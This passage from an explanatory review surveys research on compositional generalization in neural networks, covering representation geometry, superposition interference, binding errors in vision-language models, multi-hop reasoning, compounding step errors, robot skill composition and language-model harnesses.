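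Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, varied model size instead. They tested language models with between 60 million and 540 billion parameters on COGS, CFQ and two sets of requests in more natural language. The effect of size depended on how they adapted the model to the task:

| Method | What changes in the model | Effect of a larger model on new combinations |
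| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | all weights | none or negative, except on CFQ |
| Prompt tuning | a few added numbers | more positive |
| Examples in the prompt | nothing | positive, but usually worse than much smaller fine-tuned models |

Larger models made fewer syntax errors, but when Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned them, they were more likely to stick to patterns from the training data. In one example, the request was "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team", and the training data had few examples that combined calendar events with the company's staff structure. The smallest model correctly looked up the user's team and added its members as attendees. An 11-billion-parameter model of the same type instead titled the event "Team Meeting", using only the calendar part of what it had learned.

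These models are now old, but in newer experiments, too, size alone does little if the training data lack the right combinations. *COGITAO* (2025) tested Redhardt and colleagues' claim on visual reasoning tasks, using models of 1, 5 and 25 million parameters. With the training set fixed at 100,000 examples, larger models were no better on new combinations. Even the largest model was small, so this result doesn't rule out gains at greater sizes. It is consistent with Redhardt and colleagues' finding that a larger network helps only when there are enough training tasks.

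Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, varied both size and data in much larger language models. The models received three before-and-after examples of a transformation of coloured grids and had to write a short program for it in a language of 119 operations. Before this training, they could do none of these tasks. Ma and Anand trained them on 450 examples of single operations and up to 250 examples of two-step programs. The table shows the percentage of new two-step tasks that the models solved at least once in 64 attempts.

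| Two-step training examples | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 32 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 17.0 | 18.3 | 25.4 |
| 250 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 36.6 |

The smallest model with 250 examples did better than the largest with 100. The test tasks included 427 different pairs of operations, far more than the training examples could have shown. (The figures for the smallest and largest models come from single training runs, so small differences between sizes may be noise.)

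These gains depended on examples that required two steps. Flipping a grid from top to bottom and then from left to right is the same as a half-turn, which is a single operation in this language. When all 100 two-step examples had a one-step equivalent, the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate stayed below 1%. Even a true two-step program can look like a one-step program if the grids in the prompt are badly chosen, since a flip leaves a symmetric grid unchanged. Success was 6.9% with carelessly chosen grids and 18.3% when Ma and Anand picked grids that ruled out shorter programs. Composition equivalence therefore matters for training as well as testing, because a model learns little about combining operations from a combination that has a simpler equivalent.

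Reinforcement learning didn't make up for missing examples either. A model trained only on single operations still solved at most 1% of two-step tasks after reinforcement learning. If the model had already learned from two-step examples, reinforcement learning slightly raised its success rate when it was allowed 64 attempts, but not when it was allowed 512.

In language, the values of a factor can also be kinds of phrase. COGS has many nouns but few kinds of noun phrase, and Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) argue in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* that this is why its structural cases are so much harder than its lexical ones. "A cat" and "the mice" are built the same way, while "a cat on a mat" is built differently. The number of ways to build a type of phrase is its *type diversity*, which can increase without adding examples. Moisio and colleagues added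 adjectives, plurals and verb tenses to COGS and generated more than a hundred variants of SCAN. Higher type diversity went along with better generalization, to the same degree in lexical and structural cases. This suggests that the near-zero scores on structural cases reflect a narrow training set more than a basic limit of Transformers.

But diversity can slow learning. *Facts in Stats* (2025) trained small language models on invented facts placed in varied surrounding text, and tested whether they could recall the facts in new combinations of familiar text patterns and positions. With little diversity, recall failed completely, and using ten layers instead of four did not fix it. Moderate diversity gave the best results partway through training, and high diversity caught up only after much longer training. An early comparison of the training sets would therefore have underrated the most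 diverse one, much as early stopping hid later gains on COGS.

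## How networks encode the parts, and which pairings fail

What a network has learned about black things and cats must show up in its internal activity. For every input, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, which you can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers have studied where combinations lie in this space to explain why some networks generalize and to predict which combinations a network will get wrong.

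The simplest arrangement is *linear factorization*, in which every value has its own vector and the point for a combination is the sum of its values' vectors:

point for "black cat" = **u**(black) + **u**(cat)

Suppose a layer represents its input with only two numbers. In a tidy code, colour uses the first number and species the second, so black is (1, 0), white is (−1, 0), cat is (0, 1) and dog is (0, −1). In an overlapping code, black and white stay the same, but cat is (−0.8, 0.6) and dog is (0.8, −0.6), so dog points partly in the same direction as black.

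| | Tidy code | Overlapping code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| black cat | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0.6) |
| black dog | (1, −1) | (1.8, −0.6) |
| white cat | (−1, 1) | (−1.8, 0.6) |
| white dog | (−1, −1) | (−0.2, −0.6) |

In the tidy code, the first number gives the colour and the second gives the species. The two directions are *orthogonal* (at right angles), so changing the species doesn't affect the colour reading. In the overlapping code, the first number is 1.8 for a black dog but only 0.2 for a black cat, so a small disturbance could make the cat look white.

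The overlapping code still contains the colour. If you add 0.6 times the first number to 0.8 times the second, you get 0.6 for both black animals and −0.6 for both white ones. The sum cancels out the species, but black and white are 1.2 apart instead of 2, so the same noise causes more mistakes.

A network also has to find that better reading. Standard training of a linear classifier eventually puts the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. If the black cat is missing from training, the nearest examples of different colours in the overlapping code are the black dog and the white dog. The boundary goes halfway between them, where the first number is 0.8, so the black cat, at 0.2, is classified as white. If the white cat is missing instead, training finds the better reading and the classifier gets the white cat right. With the tidy code, the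 colour boundary is at zero whichever animal is missing, so the classifier always gets the missing animal right.

### When the code has to be orthogonal

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved a general version of this. They take a network's representation as fixed, train linear classifiers on some of the combinations, and ask what the representation must be like for the classifiers to work on all of them. They set three conditions. *Divisibility* means the representation space has a region for every combination. *Transferability* means classifiers trained on any permitted training set label every combination correctly. *Stability* means classifiers trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

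The theorem covers *k* factors with two values each. It holds under either of two rules for which training sets are permitted. The first permits every set of 2^(*k*−1) + 1 combinations, which is one more than half the grid. The second permits every set of *k* + 1 combinations that consists of one combination and the *k* others that differ from it in a single value. For colour and species, both rules permit any three of the four animals. If the representation meets all three demands, it must be a sum of one vector per value, and the change from black to white must be orthogonal to the change from cat to dog.

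The proof uses the same boundary as the example. If only some training points determined the boundary's position, a training set without them would move the boundary and change the probabilities. Stability therefore requires every training point to be equally close to the boundary. Changing a cat to a dog then can't move its point towards or away from the colour boundary, so the directions for animal and colour must be orthogonal. Conversely, a linear, orthogonal code in the same setting meets all three demands. Uselis and colleagues also proved that the space needs at least one dimension per factor, however many values each factor has.

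The overlapping code fails these strict demands, even though it contains all the information and leads to the right answer for two of the four possible missing animals. A network can therefore get a particular new combination right without an orthogonal code, but it needs one to succeed with every permitted training set and give the same probabilities each time. The theorem also assumes that the classifiers are retrained while the representation stays fixed, whereas developers usually train the whole network once on one dataset.

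To see how close real networks come, Uselis and colleagues examined three families of image models. CLIP and SigLIP learn from captioned pictures, while DINO learns from pictures alone. They estimated each value's vector by averaging the representations of all images with that value, then checked how well sums of these vectors reproduced the representations of individual images. The sums accounted for about 40–60% of the variation, compared with 12–42% in a network with random weights.

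They measured overlap with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. In the overlapping code above, it is 0.8 for "black" and "dog". The similarity between directions for different factors averaged 0.09–0.12 in the trained models and 0.32 in the random network. Training thus seems to push representations towards the form in the theorem, although about half the variation still doesn't fit it.

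Models whose representations were closer to a sum also generalized better. Uselis and colleagues measured this by training linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and testing their accuracy on others. The relationship held on all three of their main image datasets and when they varied the training share from 0.1% to 99.9%. However, the models also differ in size, data and training method, any of which could both bring the representations closer to a sum and raise accuracy.

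### Reading the parts from a working network

Redhardt and colleagues used a *linear decoder* to recover the parts from the networks they had trained on sums of matrices. The decoder predicts the strength of each matrix from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. When the network received worked examples instead of a list of strengths, a linear decoder could not recover the strengths from the examples themselves (R² = −0.23), but it could recover them from the network's third layer (R² = 0.90 on tasks held out from training). The network had converted the examples into a linear code of the parts without being trained to do so.

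How well the decoder could read the parts accounted for 84–100% of the variation in how well the networks generalized, across different amounts of data, network sizes and task descriptions. The parts are trivial to read from the plain list of strengths, but even networks that received this list lost the information in their deeper layers if they failed to generalize. A network therefore has to keep the parts separate in its deeper layers, even when its input already separates them cleanly.

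One should expect some connection of this kind. Redhardt and colleagues proved that if a model gets nearly every task right, and different tasks give different enough outputs, then some procedure can work out the parts of a task from its description. Roughly, one could identify the task from the model's outputs. This procedure could be arbitrarily complicated, so it is surprising that a weighted sum was enough.

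They repeated the test on four image generators, with prompts such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". The prompts came from more than two dozen families, including nested containers, stacked animals and objects in three colours. They used a separate model to judge whether each picture matched its prompt, and a linear decoder to try to identify the parts from the generator's internal activity. The table shows what share of the variation in success between families was accounted for by decoding.

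| Image generator | R² |
| --- | --- |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.49 |
| SD XL base 1.0 | 0.50 |
| SD 3.0 medium | 0.66 |
| SD 3.5 medium | 0.76 |

This evidence is weaker than that from the matrix tasks. The same families tended to be hard for all four generators, and a prompt with three animals in three styles may simply be harder both to draw and to decode. Comparing families also doesn't show which pairing within a family will fail.

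### Predicting failures from the angles between parts

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which individual combinations a model would fail on without running the model on them. Their method relies on *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 3,000 dimensions has room for only 3,000 mutually orthogonal directions, but a language model needs features for far more people, places, words and topics than that, so some of the features' directions must overlap.

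A result from signal processing shows that an ideal decoder can recover overlapping features exactly if only a few are active at a time and there is no noise, even when the number of features is exponential in the number of dimensions. Lu and colleagues think real networks fall short of this ideal because their activity is noisy and their later layers are imperfect decoders, so features that are active together and point in similar directions cause *interference*. They proved that, for decoders that read features with weighted sums, the possible damage from an imperfect decoder grows with the overlap between active features.

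They measure interference for a combination of *n* features with directions **a**₁ to **a**ₙ as

interference = maximum over *i* of (1/*n*) Σ |cos(**a**ᵢ, **a**ⱼ)|

where the sum runs over every other feature *j*. In other words, add up each feature's overlap with the others, take the largest total and divide it by *n*. Suppose the cosine is 0.1 for "jump" and "left", 0.2 for "jump" and "twice", and 0.6 for "left" and "twice". The totals are 0.3 for "jump", 0.7 for "left" and 0.8 for "twice", so the interference is 0.8 / 3, or about 0.27. If "left" and "twice" overlapped by only 0.1, it would be 0.1.

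In the first test, which used SCAN, Lu and colleagues trained small Transformers on 4% to 80% of the distinct commands, always with 100,000 training examples in total, and varied the models' width from 8 to 64 numbers. As in the image experiments of Sethi and colleagues, models did much better when the same number of examples covered more combinations. Accuracy on new commands rose from 17% to 96% for the narrowest models and from 79% to 99.9% for the widest. At low coverage, the words' vectors clustered by role, with actions like "jump" in one group and operators like "twice" in another, but they spread out more evenly as coverage increased.

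Within each model, errors were most common on the commands with the most interference. Ranking commands by interference predicted errors better than a random order did in every model whose accuracy was between 20% and 99%. But interference was only weakly related to whether a model got an individual command right. In the models trained on 4% or 8% of the commands, the correlation between interference and a correct answer was between −0.12 and −0.28, excluding one model that got almost every command wrong.

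### Two-hop questions and facts in other languages

Lu and colleagues tested language models, beginning with *two-hop questions*, which chain two facts, such as "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?" The parts are "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell". They kept only questions for which the model could answer both parts separately, so that every error was a failure to combine them. Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, still got 78% of the full questions wrong.

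They recorded the model's activity at the end of each single question and calculated interference from the angle between the two vectors. When they grouped the full questions by interference, the correlation between a group's interference and its accuracy was −0.855, compared with only −0.210 for individual full questions. Grouping averages out the other factors that make a question hard, so the trend is clear across groups even though interference explains only about 4% of the variation between individual full questions.

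Another way to test the method is to rank the questions by interference and check how well the ranking puts failures first. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the failure rate, here 0.784. Ranking by interference scored 0.873. It also beat the random baseline for OLMo-7B (0.836 against 0.786) and Qwen2.5-14B (0.699 against 0.603), so the result is not limited to one small model.

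The prediction depends heavily on correcting for clusters in the language model's activity. Activity clusters by topic and type of prompt, and these clusters can affect the angles more than the concepts do, so Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average before measuring the angles. Without this step, the correlation for individual questions reversed to +0.178. Within each pair of clusters, more interference still went with more errors, but the clusters had different typical angles and error rates, which hid the pattern when all the questions were pooled. The correction is reasonable, but it leaves room for judgement in Llama, where the researchers identified the clusters by inspecting plots. They used an algorithm for the other two models. The researchers also used results on a tenth of the combined questions to choose which layer to measure, so the method needs some of those results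 before it can make predictions.

The second task was recalling facts in ten languages other than English. To predict whether the model could complete "la capital de España es", Lu and colleagues took the vector for the fact from the English sentence and compared it with a set of directions along which the model's representations vary strongly in ordinary Spanish text. This method doesn't need the Spanish sentence, so it avoids translating every fact into every language.

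In Llama-3.2-3B, errors increased with interference in every language, with correlations from −0.08 for Chinese to −0.29 for Dutch. The method also beat a random ranking in 19 of 20 tests on two other models and ten languages, all except Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. That model was trained on a lot of Chinese text, and the researchers suggest it may store some facts directly in Chinese. If so, it doesn't need to combine an English fact with the Chinese language to answer the question, and the angle between them is irrelevant.

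Predictions for whole categories of questions were less reliable. The correlation between interference and accuracy across sets of two-hop questions was −0.61 in Llama-3.2-3B, but in the other two models it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

Lu and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, and did not test models that reason in writing before they answer. The tasks have short, checkable answers, and they knew in advance which concepts each question combined. An open-ended request may involve dozens of unlisted concepts, and the formula can't include a concept whose direction nobody has measured.

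### Which colour belongs to which shape

Even a perfectly orthogonal code can fail when there are several objects. With colour on one axis and animal on the other, a black cat and a white dog add up to (1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0). A white cat and a black dog give the same total, (−1, 1) + (1, −1) = (0, 0), so the sum can't show which colour belongs to which animal. Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) measures information about which features are present separately from information about which ones belong together.

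Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, divide an image into small patches and keep a vector for each, instead of adding the whole scene into one vector. But to find a purple heart, a model must compare "purple heart" with every patch, and a purple star is a partial match. If the vectors for purple, heart and star are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine similarity between "purple heart" and "purple star" is 0.5, because they share one of their two parts.

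Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, tested this on three open models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. They first measured a vector for each of 36 pairs of colour and shape, using pictures of single objects. They then showed the models pictures with 2 to 40 objects and asked whether a target, such as a purple heart, was present. Accuracy fell as the object most like the target became more similar to it. With the pictures grouped by this similarity, its correlation with accuracy was −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. The models made errors by overlooking a purple heart that was present, or by reporting an absent one after seeing, for example, a purple star and a blue heart.

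The vectors mostly reflected whether two objects shared a colour, a shape or neither, and the particular colour or shape made little difference. So these correlations may show little more than that a search is harder when other objects share a feature with the target, which psychologists have long known about people. A second experiment, in which the models had to choose which of several colours was closest to a given one, is more informative about the geometry. The models' confidence followed the similarity of their internal vectors (correlations of 0.78–0.84) more closely than distance on the colour wheel (0.60–0.66).

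A network could avoid these mix-ups by giving every pairing its own unrelated code, like the node for "A and B" in Fodor and Pylyshyn's connectionist machine. But the code for a purple star would then be no more like the code for a purple heart than the code for a green square is, so what the network learned about purple hearts would not help it with purple stars. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that the codes in Qwen2.5-VL had a correlation of 0.93 with codes built from shared parts and 0.63 with a separate code for every pairing. They also found that when the model searched for a target, its attention went mainly to objects that shared a feature with it. Savietto and colleagues call this trade-off a "curse of generalization", since the shared parts that let a model handle new pairings also make it confuse them.

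### Keeping each object's features together

People handle crowded scenes by attending to one object at a time, and models can learn to do something similar. The Molmo models learned to write each object's coordinates before giving a final count. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that while Molmo-7B wrote an object's coordinates, its internal attention moved to that object, although it had been trained only on the written output. When they replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model became more likely to write the second object's coordinates, so the attention was guiding the answer. Training other vision-language models to point in this way eliminated binding errors and helped them generalize to scenes unlike those in training. The shared code doesn't have to change, because the model no longer has to handle all the objects at once.

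Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, instead redesigned the attention mechanism around Smolensky's tensor products, with colour and shape as orthogonal roles. A yellow triangle, for example, is:

**O** = **r**(colour) ⊗ **f**(yellow) + **r**(shape) ⊗ **f**(triangle)

If the memory simply added the objects together, it would lose track of which colour went with which shape. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz therefore store each object multiplied by itself:

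**M** = **O**₁ ⊗ **O**₁ + **O**₂ ⊗ **O**₂ + …

The mechanism uses one copy of each object to find it and the other to read it. To retrieve the shape of the yellow object, it compares each object's first copy with "colour: yellow" and weights the second copy by how well the first matches. It then reads the shape role of the result, which gives the filler "triangle". A final step can transform this filler and attach it to a new role.

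In their experiments, the network received two objects and the name of a factor, and had to copy that factor's value from one object to the other. For example, it might have to give a square the colour of a red circle after training without any red squares. A single layer of the new mechanism made smaller errors on the held-out red squares than a single layer of ordinary attention or of a *residual network*, another standard design. It also did better when the researchers added a component that mixed shape and colour so that they interacted.

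The task suits a mechanism built to look up one property and attach it elsewhere, and the network received each object's factors directly instead of finding them in an image. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz note that the advantage might disappear in networks with many layers. They did not test the mechanism in a vision-language model, so it is not yet known whether it would prevent those models' binding errors.

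### Whether the geometry causes the failures

Most of this evidence is correlational. Good coverage could produce both orthogonal codes and correct answers without the codes causing the correct answers, and in the SCAN models coverage did change both.

To test this, Lu and colleagues trained 75 SCAN models on the same data from different random starting points. If interference only reflected the training data, a ranking calculated from one model would predict another model's errors as well as it predicted that first model's errors. For each model, they ordered all 75 predictions of its errors from worst to best. The model's own prediction came 42nd on average, compared with 38th by chance. The difference is statistically significant, so the geometry contains something specific to each model. But the difference is small, and other models' rankings predicted the errors nearly as well, which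 suggests that most of what interference predicts here comes from the shared data.

Changing a network's activity directly gives stronger evidence about cause. Savietto and colleagues took the part of each patch's vector that pointed towards one colour and turned it towards another:

**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **v**₁)**v**₁ + (**h** · **v**₁)**v**₂

Here **h** is the patch's vector, and **v**₁ and **v**₂ are the directions for the old and new colours. With red as the old colour and blue as the new one, Qwen2.5-VL described a photograph of a red rose as a blue rose. Across 300 such changes to photographs, the three models reported the new colour 85–96% of the time. These directions came from averaging the models' activity. Directions taken from trained classifiers worked only 3.7% of the time in two of the three models, so a model does not necessarily use a direction from which researchers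 can read a colour. The same caution applies to the decoding results of Redhardt and colleagues.

The rose experiment shows that the models use these colour directions, but not that overlap between directions causes errors. Showing that would require changing only the angle between two parts' directions in a trained network and checking whether the network starts or stops failing on that pairing, which none of these studies does. The new attention mechanism has orthogonal roles built in, but it also changes how the network stores and retrieves objects, so its better results can't be credited to orthogonality alone.

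Encoding parts orthogonally doesn't guarantee success either, since a later layer can still combine them incorrectly. Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models, for example, gave sums that were too small even when every part had its own separate code. Separate codes are also not enough for a two-hop question, because the model has to find the author before it can look up the author's birth year.

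## Chaining known steps into a new procedure

Answering "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?" requires knowing that George Orwell wrote the book and that he was born in 1903. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) calls the entity that links two such facts, here Orwell, the *bridge*. The question never names him, so a model that answers directly has to identify him internally and then use the result to look up his birth year before it produces the answer. It might correctly answer both "Who wrote *1984*?" and "When was George Orwell born?" and still answer the combined question with 1949, the year the book came out.

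Press and colleagues named this failure the *compositionality gap* in 2022. The gap was large in the small Llama model that Lu and colleagues tested. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), later studies found that the failures vary between subject areas, and that a model often identifies the bridge correctly but does not use it in its higher layers. This fits Kohli and colleagues' explanation of why ordinary Transformers fail to chain some of the facts they know.

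A right answer doesn't prove that the model chained the facts, either. Text about *1984* often mentions when its author was born, so a model could link the book to 1903 directly. If *f* maps a book to its author and *g* maps a person to their birth year, the answer for a book *x* is *g*(*f*(*x*)), but a model can store that answer without computing *f*(*x*). Khandelwal and Pavlick note in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) that it is an open question whether models that solve such tasks do so compositionally.

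Models can learn to chain facts internally, but Chang and colleagues found that this takes a lot of data. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024) reports that LLaMA models needed more examples to learn a combined task than to relearn all of its sub-tasks from scratch. If the models had reused what they already knew, they should have needed fewer examples.

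### Writing down the steps

The problem gets much easier if the model first writes "The author of *1984* is George Orwell". The name is now part of the input, so it passes through all the layers again, and the rest of the task is a question about one fact. The number of layers no longer limits how many steps the model can chain. This is why models that worked step by step could handle new sequences of lookups on which models that answered directly scored zero.

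But later steps rely on what the model has already written. If it writes "Aldous Huxley" instead, it can look up Huxley's birth year correctly and still give the wrong answer, 1894.

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues argued that such errors compound, so accuracy falls quickly as tasks grow. They represented each task as a *computation graph*, a diagram of every intermediate result and the results it depends on. In long multiplication, for example, products of single digits feed into sums and carries. They reported in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that Transformers could do the individual steps but failed to combine them, and that success depended heavily on having seen large parts of the required graph in training.

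If each step is right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any error spoils the result, then the chance that all *n* steps are right is *p*^*n*.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.95 |

A model that is 99% accurate on each step will therefore fail almost 40% of 50-step tasks. The table also shows that a model with a tenth of the error rate per step can complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, so a small improvement in per-step accuracy can look like a new ability on long tasks.

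The usual reply is that errors can be corrected. Suppose the model checks each step and retries when it finds a mistake, and that the check catches nine errors in ten and never rejects a correct step. An accepted step is then right with probability 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1), or about 0.999, and the chance of getting 50 steps right rises from 0.61 to 0.95. This only works if each new attempt has a fresh chance of success, since a model that makes the same mistake every time gains nothing from retrying.

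Steps can also become harder as the chain grows, in which case the formula overestimates accuracy. The rate of decline also depends on the task, so no single figure for accuracy per step describes a model. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models got further with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose solution repeats one pattern of moves, than with puzzles about measuring water with jugs.

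### Combining methods in mathematics

In many mathematical problems, the solver has to work out which methods to use and how to combine them, not just follow a chain of lookups. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, tested this with problems generated from 40 templates, each built around one method. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems that each needed only one of two methods. They then tested it on problems that needed both.

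One pair of skills was finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The combined problem was to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. These factor into (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4), so the answer is *x*² + 1.

Training improved the separate skills, often to more than 69% accuracy, but accuracy on the combined problems typically rose by less than six percentage points. In follow-up tests, accuracy on the original pairings of skills rose by 7.5–15 points, but replacing one or both skills greatly reduced or removed the gain.

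These results are weaker evidence against recombination than they seem, because the model hadn't always mastered the parts. In one pairing, its accuracy rose from 13% to 69% on questions about rotated polygons, but only from 6% to 16% on counting patterns in strings. If a combined problem needs both skills, and success at one is independent of success at the other, even a model that combined them perfectly would get only about 11% right (0.69 × 0.16). Sun and colleagues also chose combined problems that can't be solved by applying one method after the other. In the polynomial example, the solver must realize that polynomials have common divisors much as whole numbers do. A model that is good at combining methods could still fail because it lacks this insight.

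Sun and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. The models' accuracy fell from near 100% on the simplest problems to nearly zero as complexity increased. They often found the right answer early and then spent most of their effort verifying it. While checking, some replaced sound reasoning with an error and then built on that error.

### New maps and longer routes

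Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, tested models on new problems separately from longer ones by having them find the shortest route on a map. The task suits this purpose because any stretch of a shortest route is itself a shortest route between its ends, so long solutions have the same kind of parts as short ones.

The models did well on maps they had never seen but consistently failed on longer routes. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's terms, they were fairly systematic but not productive. Tong and colleagues attribute the failures to instability when the procedure repeats. The coverage of the training data limited what the models could do. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but didn't raise that limit. Extra computation while answering improved results, but the models still failed on longer routes.

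### Robots that ignore half the instruction

For robots, the steps are physical skills. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot had to pick up one of four coloured cubes and place it on one of four coloured plates. The training demonstrations showed only the four same-colour pairs, such as the yellow cube on the yellow plate. After standard training on these, three pretrained models succeeded on 99–100% of attempts at the demonstrated pairs and 1–8% of attempts at the other 12.

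A real robot told to put the blue cube on the green plate picked up the blue cube but put it on the blue plate. The problem is the same as with the black dogs and white cats. Every cube in the demonstrations went to the plate of its own colour, so a robot that ignored the second half of the instruction would have made no mistakes in training. Once the gripper holds a blue cube, the camera image alone predicts the blue plate.

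Yang, Na and colleagues trained the models on separate picking and placing segments, then ran the required skills in order. The success rate was still only 13–26% on new pairs and at most 6% on tasks with a third step, pressing a coloured button. Dividing a task into familiar steps doesn't help much if the model still relies on the image to decide what to do.

Their own method, CRAFT, did much better with the same demonstrations. It takes an image from one demonstration and changes the instruction, for example to "pick up the green cube and place it on the yellow plate". No recorded movement matches that image and instruction, but other recordings show the robot picking up the green cube in different scenes. The model uses the image and the changed instruction to compute an internal code for the skill it needs at that point. The method then combines this code with the image from one of those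 other recordings and trains the model to predict the recorded movement. The code therefore has to represent picking up the green cube, whatever combination the original demonstration showed.

With CRAFT, the three models succeeded on 64–84% of attempts at new pairs and 32–63% of attempts at new three-step tasks. On the real robot, successes on new pairs rose from 9 to 43 out of 60 attempts. CRAFT needs no new demonstrations, but it needs labels, supplied here by another model, for which skill is under way at each moment. It also relies on the skills coming in a fixed order, so it has not been shown to work when the robot must choose the order itself.

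### Making every step familiar

Language models often work inside a *harness*, a program that controls what text the model receives, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. In the most common design, the harness gives the model, at every step, a transcript of everything it has done so far. After a few hundred steps, this transcript may be unlike anything in training, even if the next step is easy.

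Zhang and Khattab argued in a July 2026 post that a better harness can do much of the generalizing. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) developed and tested this argument in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. They think today's Transformers compose skills unreliably, even when the models have every skill a task requires. A harness can avoid the problem by giving each model call a short input of a familiar kind, even though the task as a whole is new. They call such a task *locally in-distribution*.

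The main example is the *Recursive Language Model*, a harness that keeps long documents outside the model's input. Suppose the task is to count how many of the thousands of questions in a file are about a place. The model writes a program that cuts the file into pieces, calls a fresh copy of the model to label each piece, and adds up the results. If the file is eight times longer, the program makes more calls, but each call looks the same as before.

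Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks and tested it on versions 2–64 times longer. With the recursive harness, scores on the long tasks rose along with scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often learned the short tasks better but improved less on the long ones. When ordinary code could solve the whole task, the model also generalized well with a simpler harness that let it write programs but not call copies of itself.

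They tested chaining more directly with 87 tasks that a trained 27-billion-parameter model solved 97.5% of the time. They gave the model four of these tasks in a row, revealing each one only after it had solved the one before. If the tasks were independent, the model would have completed about 90% of the chains (0.975⁴). It completed 55.2% when it worked in a single running transcript, and 77.5% after further training in which it learned to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness. Suggesting this handoff in the prompt, without the further training, lowered the figure to 47.2%. The 90% estimate may be a little high because the researchers had picked tasks the model was good at, but chaining itself clearly reduced the model's success rate.

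### Why the surrounding text matters

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the transcript in small Transformers trained from scratch. The models evaluated expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is shortened to 6, and adding 1 gives 7. Two models with the same design learned from the same worked solutions. One saw all the working so far, while the other saw only the current sub-problem and the answers returned to it. The table shows how often each model got the final answer right when the solution was longer than any in training.

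| Length, as a multiple of the training limit | Entire working visible (%) | Only the sub-problem visible (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–1.25 | 79.0 | 99.3 |
| 1.25–1.5 | 24.5 | 99.3 |
| 1.5–2 | 14.2 | 99.6 |
| 3–5 | 10.1 | 92.4 |
| more than 5 | 9.7 | 76.4 |

Both models got at least 99.6% right up to the training limit. If the first model had kept the same error rate per step, it would still have been about 99% accurate at 1.25–1.5 times the limit. It actually scored 24.5%, and on longer solutions it did about as well as guessing a digit. Small errors adding up over more steps can't explain that drop. The model became unreliable at the individual steps when the text around them was unfamiliar.

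Yang, Li and colleagues explain this by assuming that a learner picks the shortest rule that fits its training data. When the model is given all the working, the shortest rule may be a shortcut, such as copying an earlier value that happened to equal the answer in training. They proved that if such a rule is shorter than every rule that uses only the sub-problem, it must get some familiar sub-problem wrong when the surrounding text changes. A model that is given only the sub-problem can't make this error, because its input stays the same. But it isn't guaranteed to solve new sub-problems, and its accuracy fell at the greatest lengths, where some sub-problems were longer than any in training.

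Someone or something still has to divide the task into sub-problems. The worked solutions in this experiment already marked where each sub-problem began and ended. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, practice on short tasks raised the 27-billion-parameter model's average score on eight harder benchmarks only from 46.1 to 48.5. The average reached 58.5 when a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the practice tasks after studying examples of each benchmark and working out how to break the problems down. As with the prompts that Drozdov and colleagues wrote for CFQ, part of the solution came from outside the model being tested.

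A model might also apply a learned strategy to a task that only looks similar. For instance, adding up the counts from separate pieces works for counting questions about places, but not for counting the different places mentioned, because the same place can appear in two pieces. Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, looked for such errors, but the results were inconclusive. The only accuracy result that seemed to show them varied in size with the random seed.

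Harnesses make it hard to say what a test score measures. *How good is your harness?* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for AI agents, switching to the best harness improved scores about as much as switching to the best model. A high score may therefore show that the whole system can combine steps, even if the model can't do so reliably by itself.

### What the strongest systems can do

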